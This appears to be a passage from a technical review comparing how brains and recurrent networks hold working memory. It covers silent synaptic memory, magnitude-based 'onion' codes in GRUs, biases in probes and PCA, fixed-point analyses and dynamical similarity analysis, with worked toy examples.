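Shymkiv and Yuste compare networks trained to detect novel sounds, which requires memory, with networks trained to recognise the current sound, which does not. The population timescale of the mouse cortex fell between those of the two kinds of network. The mice were only listening, so the result indicates how long traces of a sound last but not whether the mice used them. They also include untrained networks, a control that many of the studies in earlier sections lacked.

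### Memory without activity

Stokes goes further than the dynamic-coding account and argues that a memory can survive even when no difference in firing reveals it. He describes an experiment in which monkeys remembered a position for a later eye movement while attending to another place for part of the delay. During the extra task, the activity that encoded the remembered position almost disappeared, even in trials the monkeys got right. It returned after the extra task ended.

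On this account, the synapses hold the memory. Activity during the cue temporarily changes the strength of the connections between the active neurons, and the change outlasts the activity. According to Stokes, calcium in the synapses of prefrontal cortex can sustain this change for about two seconds.

Suppose that a "left" cue raises the strength of the connections among "left" cells from 0.2 to 0.6, and that the increase fades with a time constant of two seconds:

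u(t) = 0.2 + 0.4 e^(−t/2)

After one second, the "left" connections have a strength of 0.44, while the "right" ones are still at 0.2. If all the cells have returned to resting activity, a snapshot of firing is identical after "left" and "right" cues. If both groups of cells then receive the same brief input of 1, the "left" cells pass on 0.44 and the "right" cells 0.2, so the memory becomes visible. After six seconds, the "left" strength would have fallen to 0.22, and the same input would produce almost equal outputs from the two groups.

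Stokes compares this input to the ping of a sonar. He cites earlier work in which a task-irrelevant stimulus shown during the delay produced prefrontal responses that depended on what the monkey was remembering. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (2017) simulates a similar network, in which a non-specific signal at the end of the delay can reactivate the stored item. Spontaneous reactivation during the delay could also renew the synaptic changes, allowing the network to hold the item for longer.

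Masse, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory*, tested whether recurrent networks with short-term synaptic plasticity would use it to store memories. They trained the networks on several memory tasks without building in a preference for persistent activity. The synapses could hold the information by themselves if the delay was short enough. Persistent activity emerged when a task required the network to transform the remembered information during the delay, and it increased with the amount of manipulation the task demanded.

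This result supports the silent account only for simple storage. A synapse can hold a number, but the network needs activity to change it into another. Plasticity also isn't necessary for robust memory. In *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022) found that networks with and without plasticity could maintain memories despite distractors.

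More basic objections apply to the brain. Failing to find a difference in a few hundred neurons does not show there was none, since the memory may be in weak firing, in briefly active cells or in another region. In the eye-movement data of Stroud and colleagues, same-time probes succeeded throughout the delay, so those data do not require a silent period. Direct evidence of synaptic change is scarce because researchers can seldom measure a connection between two recorded cells. In one study that Stokes cites, only 1–2% of recorded pairs had a measurable connection.

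A successful ping does not prove that synapses stored the memory. Suppose a neuron fires only when its internal voltage is above zero, and the voltage is −0.1 after one cue and −0.3 after the other. The neuron is silent in both cases. A ping that adds 0.5 raises the voltages to 0.4 and 0.2, and the firing now differs, although no synapse has changed. The ping shows that the network's response still depended on the cue, but not what stored the difference. To find out, researchers would need to measure or alter the synapses themselves, for example by blocking their short-term changes and checking whether the memory fails while activity at the cue stays normal.

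### Silent memory in artificial networks

In an artificial network, researchers can list everything that passes from one time-step to the next. If the activations are the complete state, the network cannot hold a silent memory, for the reason given in the first section. The table shows how this argument applies to several designs whose trained weights stay fixed during an episode.

| Network | What it carries forward | Where a memory can be when the usual snapshot shows no difference |
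|---|---|---|
| Plain tanh network or GRU | h in every layer | Nowhere, if the snapshot includes every layer |
| LSTM | h and c in every layer | In c, behind a closed output gate |
| Agent with an episodic store | h, c and the saved states | In the store, until the agent retrieves it |
| Mamba | Recurrent state and a short input buffer | In either, if the snapshot contains only the residual stream |
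| Network with fast-changing weights or plastic synapses | h and the temporary weights | In the temporary weights |

The most familiar equivalent is an LSTM with a closed output gate, which holds a memory in its cell state without showing it in its hidden state. Opening the gate reveals the memory, as the ping does. Similarly, anyone recording only Mamba's residual stream would miss the "Seattle" kept in its recurrent state. Both memories seem silent only when the researcher doesn't record these states, which are easy to save.

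Networks with fast-changing weights are closer to the synaptic theory. A simple version is

h(t) = tanh([W + A(t−1)] h(t−1) + U x(t))

A(t) = λ A(t−1) + η h(t) h(t)ᵀ

Training fixes W, U, λ and η. The matrix A starts each episode at zero, changes with the activity and fades at a rate set by λ, a number between 0 and 1. Because A multiplies the previous activity, it has no visible effect while h is zero. Once an input makes h non-zero, the next step depends on what A has stored. With 200 units, h contains 200 numbers and A contains 40,000, so a researcher who saves only h leaves out most of the state.

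A network cannot always use a variable stored at its synapses as memory. Miconi's learning rule builds up a record at each connection during a trial, but that record changes the weights only after the reward arrives, so it cannot affect the response in the same trial. But if learning stays on during recording, the record can carry information into the next trial.

In networks with plastic synapses, a swap can show whether the network relies on its activations or its temporary weights to remember the cue. A researcher can pause a "left" and a "right" episode in the middle of the delay, exchange only their activations, and let both episodes continue. A second test exchanges only the weights. If each response matches the cue from the episode that supplied the weights in both tests, the network was relying on the weights, even if a probe could also read the cue from the activations.

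## Information that a difference of means understates

A researcher who records activations alone will miss a memory held in temporary weights. But even a snapshot of the complete state can hold a memory that barely shows in the averages. As an illustration, take an invented unit that stores three symbols, each +1 or −1, as

h = x₁ + x₂/3 + x₃/9

The eight possible sequences give eight different values, from −1.44 to 1.44, so anyone who knows the formula can recover the symbols in order from the unit's value. For example, if h is 0.56, x₁ must be +1 because h is positive. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.44, so x₂ is −1. Adding back 1/3 leaves −0.11, so x₃ is −1.

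Suppose a researcher who does not know the formula records the unit in many episodes, with all eight sequences equally common, and compares the two values of one symbol at a time.

| Symbol | Mean difference | Standardised difference | Share of the unit's variance | Sequences that the best single threshold reads correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 5.69 | 89% | 8 of 8 |
| x₂ | 0.67 | 0.66 | 10% | 6 of 8 |
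| x₃ | 0.22 | 0.21 | 1% | 5 of 8 |

By these measures, the unit retains almost no information about x₃. With 100 episodes per condition, the difference in means would usually fall short of significance at the 5% level. A threshold on h does little better than guessing because x₃ alternates −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on from the lowest value of h to the highest.

The standardised difference is small because x₁ and x₂ vary within each condition and have much larger effects. If the researcher compares only episodes with the same first two symbols, the difference is still 2/9, but nothing else varies, so x₃ is easy to read. However, x₃ is fragile, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would corrupt it about one time in seven but almost never corrupt x₁.

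The mean difference also works much better for changing x₃ than for reading it. Adding that difference, 2/9, to any value with x₃ = −1 gives exactly the value for the same first two symbols with x₃ = +1.

### Copying a sequence with a gated recurrent unit

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code of this kind in small trained networks. They used GRUs, which update their state as follows:

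z(t) = σ(W_z x(t) + U_z h(t−1) + b_z)

r(t) = σ(W_r x(t) + U_r h(t−1) + b_r)

u(t) = tanh(W_h x(t) + U_h (r(t) ⊙ h(t−1)) + b_h)

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) + z(t) ⊙ u(t)

The update gate z sets how far each unit moves from its old value towards a new candidate u. The reset gate r sets how much of the old state goes into that candidate. Csordás and colleagues chose the GRU over the LSTM because the GRU has a single state to intervene on.

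Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes to copy sequences of one to nine random symbols from a set of 30. Each network read a sequence, then a start marker, and then had to write the sequence out, receiving each output as its next input. The networks with 48 units copied 95% of sequences without error, those with 64 units copied 97%, and the larger ones copied almost all of them. The relevant snapshot is the state after the last symbol, because everything the network writes has to come from it.

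### Three accounts of the stored sequence

Csordás and colleagues began with the answer suggested by the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks represent features as directions in activation space. The strong version of the hypothesis applies to every feature, and the weak version only to some. In the copying task, each position in the sequence would then have its own subspace, a set of directions that no other position uses.

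To test this, the researchers swapped parts of states between episodes. Suppose one sequence is "m d t c" and another is "k r a w". If each position has its own subspace, copying the contents of positions 1 and 3 from the second state into the first should make the network output "k d a c". The subspaces may not line up with single units, so they froze the network and trained a rotation of its state and an assignment of each rotated dimension to at most one position.

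This failed in the smaller networks, so they next proposed that the networks store pairs of neighbouring symbols. Pairs would suit a network that sees its own output. Having just written "d", it could look up the stored pair that begins with "d" and write the other member. (Repeated symbols would need some further mechanism.)

Pairs did not explain the smallest networks either, but the update gates were more informative. In a network with 1,024 units, different units closed their gates sharply at different positions, so each group of units kept a different symbol. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together. Gates of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.07 on three successive symbols, for example, would give those symbols weights of about 0.45, 0.19 and 0.07 in the state. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the small networks store every symbol in the same directions and mark its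 position by its magnitude. They call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

The network can remove the layers one at a time because it receives its own output as input. The symbol with the largest magnitude dominates the state, so the network writes it first. It then subtracts that symbol from the state when the symbol comes back as input, and the next symbol becomes the largest. In a toy version, Csordás and colleagues made each symbol 0.4 times the size of the one before. The factor has to stay below 0.5 for the earliest remaining symbol to outweigh all the later ones combined. With a factor of 0.6, the next three symbols could add up to 1.18 times the first.

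To test the idea in the trained networks, they replaced the symbol at position j by adding a scaled difference between two learned vectors, one for each symbol:

h_new = h + s(j) ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

s(j) = g γ^j + β j + b

The scale s(j) has one entry per unit, and its main part grows or shrinks exponentially with position. The table gives the share of edited states from which the network produced the intended sequence.

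| What the intervention assumes | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The paper's introduction describes networks with 128 or more units as having position-specific subspaces. The interventions clearly support this only for networks with 512 or more. The 256-unit networks seem to store pairs, and the 128-unit networks do so only partly.

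The position test was also harder than the others because it changed about half of the symbols at once. A method that placed each symbol correctly half of the time would place four correctly in only 6% of cases. The pair test changed only one symbol and would have succeeded in any network with a separate subspace for each position, so its score of 1% is better evidence that the smallest networks have no such subspaces.

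The last row is not decisive on its own, because the magnitude intervention also works in large networks that do have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think the intervention can imitate those subspaces, because all the networks close their gates in order and the intervention gives each unit its own rate of decay. When γ and β were fixed at 1 instead of learned, accuracy fell to 21%, so the scaling matters. But the argument that the smallest networks use *only* magnitude depends on the failure of the other two interventions.

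A comparison with networks that received no feedback while writing strengthens the evidence for that failure. Csordás and colleagues trained probes on the final states of both kinds of network, each with 64 units.

| Probe | Networks trained with feedback | Networks trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Small feedforward network | 4% | 95% |
| GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |
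| GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Probe that peels off one layer at a time | 97% | 96% |

The pair intervention also worked in 95% of cases in the 64-unit networks without feedback, so it can find subspaces in a state of this size when they exist. These networks were the same size as those with the layered code and were trained on the same sequences, but with no feedback to peel with, they stored the sequences in a form that a linear probe could read. The layered code is therefore not just a consequence of having few units.

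These accuracies are presumably for whole sequences, because randomly guessing a single symbol among 30 would already be right about 3% of the time. A linear probe might still have decoded the first symbol well, as a threshold decodes x₁ in the opening example. The results from Csordás and colleagues apply only to the probes they trained, so they don't establish their claim that a layered code is impossible to decode without feedback. A large enough probe could carry out the peeling steps internally.

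### In what sense the code is non-linear

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis as follows: a network encodes information as a weighted sum of feature vectors. The opening formula is such a sum, and so, roughly, is the state of a small copying network. The code is non-linear in how it is read, because no direction isolates one position. Every direction that picks up one layer also picks up the others.

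A mean difference can be useful for an intervention and nearly useless for a probe. If the other symbols are balanced across the conditions, subtracting the means cancels their contributions and leaves the vector that turns one symbol into another at the chosen position. Adding that vector changes the symbol correctly, but projecting a single snapshot onto it mixes in all the other symbols.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the copying networks among the counterexamples to the strong version. They argue that the weak version, which covers only "some" features, is hard to test because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. They propose that any claim should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data, and state how much error it allows. By their definition, x₃ in the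 opening example has a linear representation only if one accepts errors in three of eight cases. The copying results support their proposal, since the answer for one task changed with both the network's size and its feedback.

The choice of feature can matter just as much. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. If half the snapshots come from Black's turns and half from White's, a unit that is +1 for the mover's pieces and −1 for the opponent's averages zero for both colours. Comparing snapshots at the same move number would largely avoid this, because the same player is nearly always about to move.

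Averages can also cancel when a feature's values lie on a shape such as a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. Moving the hidden state along such a circle predictably changed the models' answers to arithmetic questions about days or months. If the twelve months are evenly spaced, the odd-numbered and even-numbered months both average to the centre of the circle, so the difference between their means is zero even though the position on the circle identifies the month exactly.

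It is less clear why the small copying networks used layers. Csordás and colleagues point out that a separate direction for each symbol at each position would require nearly 300 directions in a 64-dimensional space. But linear codes may be able to hold far more features than there are units, an idea called superposition, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) discusses. The 64-unit networks without feedback also succeeded using subspaces. Feedback probably made layers the easier solution, and the limited number of dimensions made subspaces harder to use.

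Csordás and colleagues doubted that a layered code would suit tasks that need access to stored items in arbitrary order, and they did not know whether it would appear in networks trained on natural data. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) reports a related code in a recurrent network trained on natural words. The network encodes a speech sound's position through a decaying magnitude and a systematic rotation, and a model with both fits better than models with magnitude alone, with fewer parameters. The magnitude component also appeared in recordings from the human superior temporal gyrus, and the predictability of the sounds did not explain it. In such a code, the mean-difference vector for a given pair of sounds would shrink and turn from one position to the next.

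### Small differences for features that matter equally

Linear probes failed in the small copying networks. In other networks, a linear output layer reads a feature perfectly, but the feature's mean difference is small compared with those of other features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to compute several independent features of each input, with a separate output for each, so they knew which features a network computed and could check how well it computed each one.

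In the simplest experiment, a feedforward network learned to compute two features from 32 binary inputs. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network computed both perfectly on examples it had not seen in training. The researchers then measured how much variance each feature explained in the last layer before the output.

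For a feature with two equally common values, this measure follows directly from the mean-difference vector d:

share of variance = |d|² / (4V)

where |d| is the length of the vector and V is the sum of all the units' variances. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the shares as over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. The easy feature's mean-difference vector was therefore at least three times as long, although the network reported both features equally well.

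Part of the gap came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance kept growing long afterward, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap arose because a network can compute a hard feature in different ways. It can work out whether four inputs have an odd sum through different intermediate steps, which leave different patterns in its activations. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every combination of the four inputs.

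Features present in only 10% of examples also explained less variance than features present in 50%. Some of this difference follows from the formula for a feature's share of the variance, p(1 − p)|d|²/V, where p is the fraction of examples that contain the feature. A 10% feature therefore explains only 36% as much variance as a 50% feature with an equally long mean-difference vector. This makes the result weaker evidence about differences of means than the result for easy and hard features.

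The pattern was common but had exceptions:

| Network | Task | What explained more variance |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Binary inputs | One input, compared with the parity of four |
| Transformer, decoder | Letter sequences | Simple matches, and features reported earlier |
| Transformer, encoder | Strings of nested brackets | Depth of nesting, a structural feature |
| Convolutional network | Images of single objects | Colour, the easiest feature |
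| Convolutional network with skip connections (ResNet) | The same images | Shape, the hardest feature |

With one common training algorithm and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, even the feedforward networks slightly favoured the hard feature. A researcher therefore cannot correct a measured difference by assuming it understates complex features by a fixed factor.

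None of these networks was recurrent, but *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) reports a similar mismatch between how much activity varies along a direction and how much the network uses that direction. It compares networks trained on the same movement task with small or large output weights. The two directions of greatest variance reproduced the output almost perfectly when the weights were small (R² = 0.99) but reproduced almost none of it when they were large (R² = 0.005). With large output weights, a small amount of activity can control the output, so most of the variance can reflect something else.

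### How variance biases the usual analyses

A difference of means most directly understates a unit's information when it is used to rank units. In the feedforward networks, most units responded to the easy feature, and even units with information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. That extra variation increases the denominator of the standardised difference, which lowers the unit's rank. Matching the conditions on the easy feature removes the extra variation, but only if the researcher already knows that the easy feature is there.

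A further invented example shows why several units together can be better than the ranking suggests. Let a and b be independent features, each +1 or −1, with

h₁ = a + 0.1b, h₂ = a

Grouping the hidden states by b gives a mean-difference vector of (0.2, 0). Unit 1 has a standardised difference of 0.2, unit 2 has none, and the best threshold on unit 1 classifies b correctly in three cases out of four. But h₁ − h₂ equals 0.1b, which identifies b without error. Unit 2 has no information about b by itself, but it is needed to remove a. A linear probe fitted to both units would find this combination, while a projection onto the mean-difference vector would miss it.

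Principal component analysis has a stronger bias towards a. It subtracts the overall average m from every recorded state and computes the covariance matrix

Σ = average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ

The first principal component is the unit vector w that maximizes wᵀΣw, the variance along w. Each later component maximizes the variance among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. In the two-unit example, the first component accounts for 99.75% of the variance and reflects almost only a. The second accounts for 0.25%, but b can be recovered perfectly from it. A researcher who kept just enough components to explain 99% of the variance would therefore discard the component that contains b.

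Lampinen and colleagues found the same effect in a trained network. When they kept only the top two components of its activations, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In a plot of the top two components, the states formed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Training on additional easy features moved the hard feature into even later components.

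The same bias affects measures of similarity between networks. Representational similarity analysis computes the distances between a network's states for every pair of inputs, then correlates them with the corresponding distances in another network. If two features lie at right angles and one explains ten times as much variance as the other, it accounts for a hundred times as much of the variation in squared distances. As a result, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy features from overlapping inputs.

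Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem, because it would also scale up small directions that are irrelevant to behaviour. The 2025 paper points out that a network with two outputs uses only two dimensions of its last layer, so most of the remaining variation has no effect on behaviour.

### Computing on encrypted states

*Representation biases* also describes a more extreme possibility, based on homomorphic encryption. Encryption preserves information but hides it from anyone without the key, and homomorphic schemes also allow computation on the data while they remain encrypted. Each step produces a new encrypted state that, when decrypted, equals the state the original computation would have reached at that step. A system can therefore compute systematically even though none of its states shows its content in any straightforward pattern. So a researcher who finds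 no readable trace of a feature cannot conclude that the system does not compute with it.

Signs are enough for a small example. To hide a symbol x, multiply it by a key k, which is +1 or −1 at random in each episode. The stored value xk is positive half of the time whatever x is, so the difference of means is zero and no probe on that value alone can beat guessing. If another value hides y with the key m, multiplying the two gives

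(xk)(ym) = (xy)(km)

This is the product xy, hidden by the new key km. The system has computed the product without exposing x or y. Fully homomorphic schemes can evaluate any algebraic circuit.

The argument shows that such systems are possible, but not that training produces them. Cryptographers design these schemes to prevent decoding, whereas ordinary training doesn't reward a network for secrecy. Lampinen and colleagues note that computing on encrypted data is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar limits may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. Also, if an agent's later observable actions depend on x, some part of its network must decode x, so running the rest of the network forward from the recorded state serves as a decoder. In the copying networks, for example, the GRU probe with feedback recovered 98% of the sequences that a linear probe could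 not read.

A more powerful decoder can find information that a difference of means misses, but if the decoder can be arbitrarily complex, its success is not evidence of what the network has learned. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that arbitrarily complex maps between a network's states and an algorithm's variables can match any network to any algorithm. The paper's maps even reached 100% accuracy in intervention tests on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

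The magnitude intervention on the copying networks avoids most of this difficulty. For a network with 64 units, it has about 2,200 learned parameters, fewer than the rotation and assignment in the subspace test that failed. It also tests a specific hypothesis about how the scale changes with position. A non-linear account can be as restrictive as a linear one if the researcher fixes its form in advance.

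### Simple readings that interventions confirm

A simple reading can still be right when an intervention supports it. Lampinen and colleagues added multiples of each feature's mean-difference vector to the states of their feedforward network. Moving along the easy feature's vector reversed the network's answer for that feature on every input without changing any of its answers for the hard one. The hard feature's vector worked just as selectively, except when the changes were extremely large. It also needed a smaller change to work, even though its difference of means would have ranked lower.

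Interventions also confirm a simple reading of the path channels in the Sokoban network. Lee and colleagues' definition of a linear representation distinguishes whether a feature can be read from whether the network uses it. A feature can pass the test of use regardless of how much of the variance it accounts for.

Such an intervention does not show that the reading is complete. Researchers usually choose what to edit using a probe, a ranking or a principal component analysis, so features that those methods miss are never tested. A strong edit can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same behaviour, making the edited feature look like the only cause.

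Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of behaviour and asking which parts of it the known features explain. In the feedforward network, changing the easy feature left every answer about the hard feature intact, so something else in the state had to support those answers. Csordás and colleagues found the layered code in a similar way. Their 64-unit networks copied 97% of sequences, but swapping subspaces accounted for almost none of that success, so they went back to look at the gates.

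## Networks trained on one task: different states, similar dynamics

The copying networks stored their sequences differently depending on their size and on whether they received feedback, so a finding about one network's state may fail in another that does the same task. Two networks can even share a snapshot and then behave differently. Suppose each has a single unit, which stands at +1 in "left" episodes and at −1 in "right" episodes at step 1, and neither receives further input. One network holds its value and the other halves it at every step:

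holding network: h(t) = h(t−1)

halving network: h(t) = 0.5 h(t−1)

The holding and halving networks have identical snapshots at step 1. At step 4 of a "left" episode, the holding network's state is 1 and the halving network's is 0.125. A snapshot therefore does not determine the rule that produced it or the states that will follow.

Repeating the usual tests at later steps might not reveal the difference between the networks either. The unit's sign identifies the condition at every step in both networks, so a cross-time test scores perfectly on both throughout. If the values vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1 at step 1, the halving network shrinks that spread as fast as it shrinks the difference between the means, and the standardised difference stays at 20 in both networks. The halving network's raw difference does fall, from 2 to 0.25, which matters once there is noise.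 If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 enters at step 4, the halving network's sign is wrong about one time in ten, while the holding network's is almost never wrong.

This ambiguity cannot arise within a single network, because the network's complete state and later inputs determine what follows. It matters when the update rule is unknown, as in a brain, or when researchers want to know whether two networks work the same way.

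### Fixed points and the motion around them

A fixed point h* is a state that the update leaves unchanged under a given input x*:

h* = F(h*, x*)

In the holding network every value is a fixed point, and in the halving network only 0 is. A line attractor, which is a continuous line of fixed points that nearby states move toward, lets a network store a quantity such as a running total. Squashing functions can instead produce a few separate fixed points. For example, a single unit with the update h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1)) has three.

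| Fixed point | Slope of the update there | A displacement of 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.96 | 0.17 | 0.0017 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.0017 |

This unit can store one bit because it settles at 0.96 from any positive value and at −0.96 from any negative value. The unstable point at 0 separates the two ranges.

The slopes come from linearisation, which replaces the update near a fixed point with a linear one:

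h(t) ≈ h* + J (h(t−1) − h*)

Each entry J_ij of the matrix J is the rate at which the next value of unit i changes with the present value of unit j. When there are many units, the eigenvalues of J determine how a displacement changes, as the slope does for a single unit. A displacement along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves at every step. It stays the same size if the eigenvalue is 1 and grows if the eigenvalue is larger than 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the displacement rotate, as in the rotating-memory example.

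Researchers find the fixed points of larger networks numerically. They hold the input constant, start from a state that the network has visited, and adjust that state to reduce

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x*) − h|²

which is zero only at a fixed point. Searching from many starting states yields a collection of fixed points, though it can miss some. Some searches end at slow points, where the state barely moves over the length of the task, and researchers usually count these as fixed points too. In an LSTM the search has to cover h and c together.

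### Three tasks and thousands of networks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this search to find out what networks trained on one task have in common. They trained four architectures (plain recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and a simpler gated design) with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. They used 30 random seeds for each of the 96 configurations, which gave 2,880 networks per task.

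In the first task, three inputs occasionally pulse to +1 or −1, and the network has to output the most recent pulse on each. In the second, a constant input sets the frequency of a sine wave the network has to produce. In the third, context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue, and has to output the running total of the cued stream.

To compare two networks' states on the same inputs, Maheswaranathan and colleagues kept the principal components that held about 95% of each network's variance, then averaged the canonical correlations between the two sets of components. The dropped components can carry low-variance information that a network uses, as shown in the previous section. On all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function.

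The fixed points varied much less. On the pulse task, a representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered signs, roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them routed the state from one corner to another. The researchers started each network slightly away from each of its fixed points, 100 times per point, and recorded where the state went. The resulting tables of transition probabilities, one per network, were very similar across architectures.

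On the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point for each input, and the linearised motion around it rotated at close to the required frequency. On the integration task, they had an approximate line attractor for each cue. The arrangement of these attractors clustered by activation function, but not strongly by architecture. Architecture did affect how many directions the networks used to accumulate the total. A plain network used one direction, with an eigenvalue of about 1, whereas gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and used several directions. The eigenvalue has to be close to 1 because an episode lasts 30 steps, and a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.9 would keep only 4% of an early input over that time.

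Some of the contrast between states and fixed points comes from how the study measured them. A table of transitions omits the positions of the fixed points, so it can vary in fewer ways than the states can. The comparison also requires two networks to have the same number of fixed points, a limitation that Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge. On the pulse task, they discarded networks that did not have the most common number of fixed points, and those networks are the clearest exceptions to a shared arrangement. But they made up less than 10% of the population, so the similarity among the rest is still a substantial finding.

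Correlations between states can also suggest a similarity unrelated to the task, because shared inputs alone can make states correlate. In one example from the integration task, the states of two untrained networks correlated more strongly with those of a trained tanh network than the states of a trained ReLU network did.

### What the task requires and what training favours

Thousands of networks may develop the same fixed points either because the task requires them or because the usual training favors one solution among many. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. They trained 40 ordinary tanh networks on context-dependent integration, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights, and all 40 developed the familiar line attractors. They then trained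 another network on the same task with an added penalty for activity that could linearly predict an ordinary network's activity. The penalty excluded the activity that drives the output, which must be similar in any network that does the task.

The penalised network learned the task without using line attractors to store the total. Its state oscillated, and the paths for the two contexts differed more in shape than in the region of state space they occupied. On the pulse task, penalised networks remembered all three signs without fixed-point attractors. These networks tended to use dynamic codes. The shared fixed points in the larger study are good evidence about networks trained in the standard way, but a brain, or a network trained under different pressures, might do the same task differently.

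The same researchers analysed some of those pressures mathematically in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026), using linear networks that must reproduce a number after a delay. If the weights must be small, the best network holds the number along a single persistent direction, much like the holding network above. If the total activity must be small, the best networks resemble a chain that passes the number through many directions and amplifies it in time for the output. A snapshot midway through the delay would show the number on the output direction in the first kind of network, but mostly on other directions in the second. The chain's drawback is that it amplifies noise along with the number.

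Ordinary training does not always lead to one solution. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) reports that some networks trained on a logical AND task settled at fixed points and others oscillated, while all networks learned an oscillation task with a limit cycle. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), the varied behaviour of networks trained on one task came from a handful of mechanisms. A researcher may therefore need to study several networks, but need not expect each one to work differently.

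### Comparing how states evolve

Fixed points are hard to match when networks have different numbers of them or, like the oscillating networks, do not use them for memory. Dynamical similarity analysis, which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the matching. A researcher joins each recorded state to several earlier ones in a longer vector, a step intended to make nonlinear motion closer to linear. After reducing these vectors to their main components, the researcher fits a matrix A that predicts each vector from the one before. The distance between networks X and Y is then

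d = min over C of ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the holding and halving networks, A is 1 and 0.5. With one unit, C can only be 1 or −1, which cancels, so the distance is 0.5 even though the snapshots at step 1 were identical. For two copies of the rotating-memory network with their axes turned by 45 degrees, the distance is 0, because C undoes the turn.

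Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues tested dynamical similarity analysis on networks whose similarity they could predict, in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024). The full task was to compare two stimuli, wait, and choose the weaker. Reference networks learned it directly. Other networks first learned some or all of its component tasks, and in most groups the researchers froze everything except the input weights before training on the full task. Earlier work suggested that networks trained on more of the components would end up more like the reference networks.

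With 72 networks per training condition, dynamical similarity analysis gave the predicted order: untrained networks were furthest from the reference, partly pretrained ones were closer, and fully pretrained ones were closest. Two measures that compare the shapes of the paths did not give this order. However, dynamical similarity analysis did not distinguish between different amounts of partial overlap in training, and its distances explained only 12% of the variation in how far two networks differed in accuracy. When Guilhot and colleagues compared noisy copies of the same simulated attractor, its distances also stayed further from zero than those of the other two measures. A raw distance therefore needs a baseline, such as the distance between two recordings of one network.

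They also applied the method to Mamba. Most of the trained models had dynamics similar to those of untrained ones, so the researchers suggested that training had mainly changed how later layers read the state. They call this result exploratory. If it is right, a variable may separate conditions in Mamba's state even before training, which makes the untrained control especially important.

Computing time is a practical obstacle, since comparing every pair among 2,880 networks takes about 4.1 million comparisons, or 48 days at one second each. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduced quicker ways to find C and an automatic choice of how many components to keep. The new versions ran about 15 times faster than the original. In tests on a simulated ring of neurons that tracks direction, bending the ring's path through state space left the distance almost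 unchanged, while removing neurons until the ring became a line raised it sharply. Procrustes analysis, which superimposes the paths themselves, reacted to the bending but did not detect the change from ring to line.

The user still has to choose how many earlier states to include and how far apart to space them. Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delays spaced six steps apart, which spans nearly 200 time-steps. The method cannot be used with only one snapshot per episode.

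Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Beyond DSA*. They count two systems as the same if a one-to-one relabelling of states turns one into the other. If f and g are the two updates and φ is the relabelling, this requires

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)) for every state x

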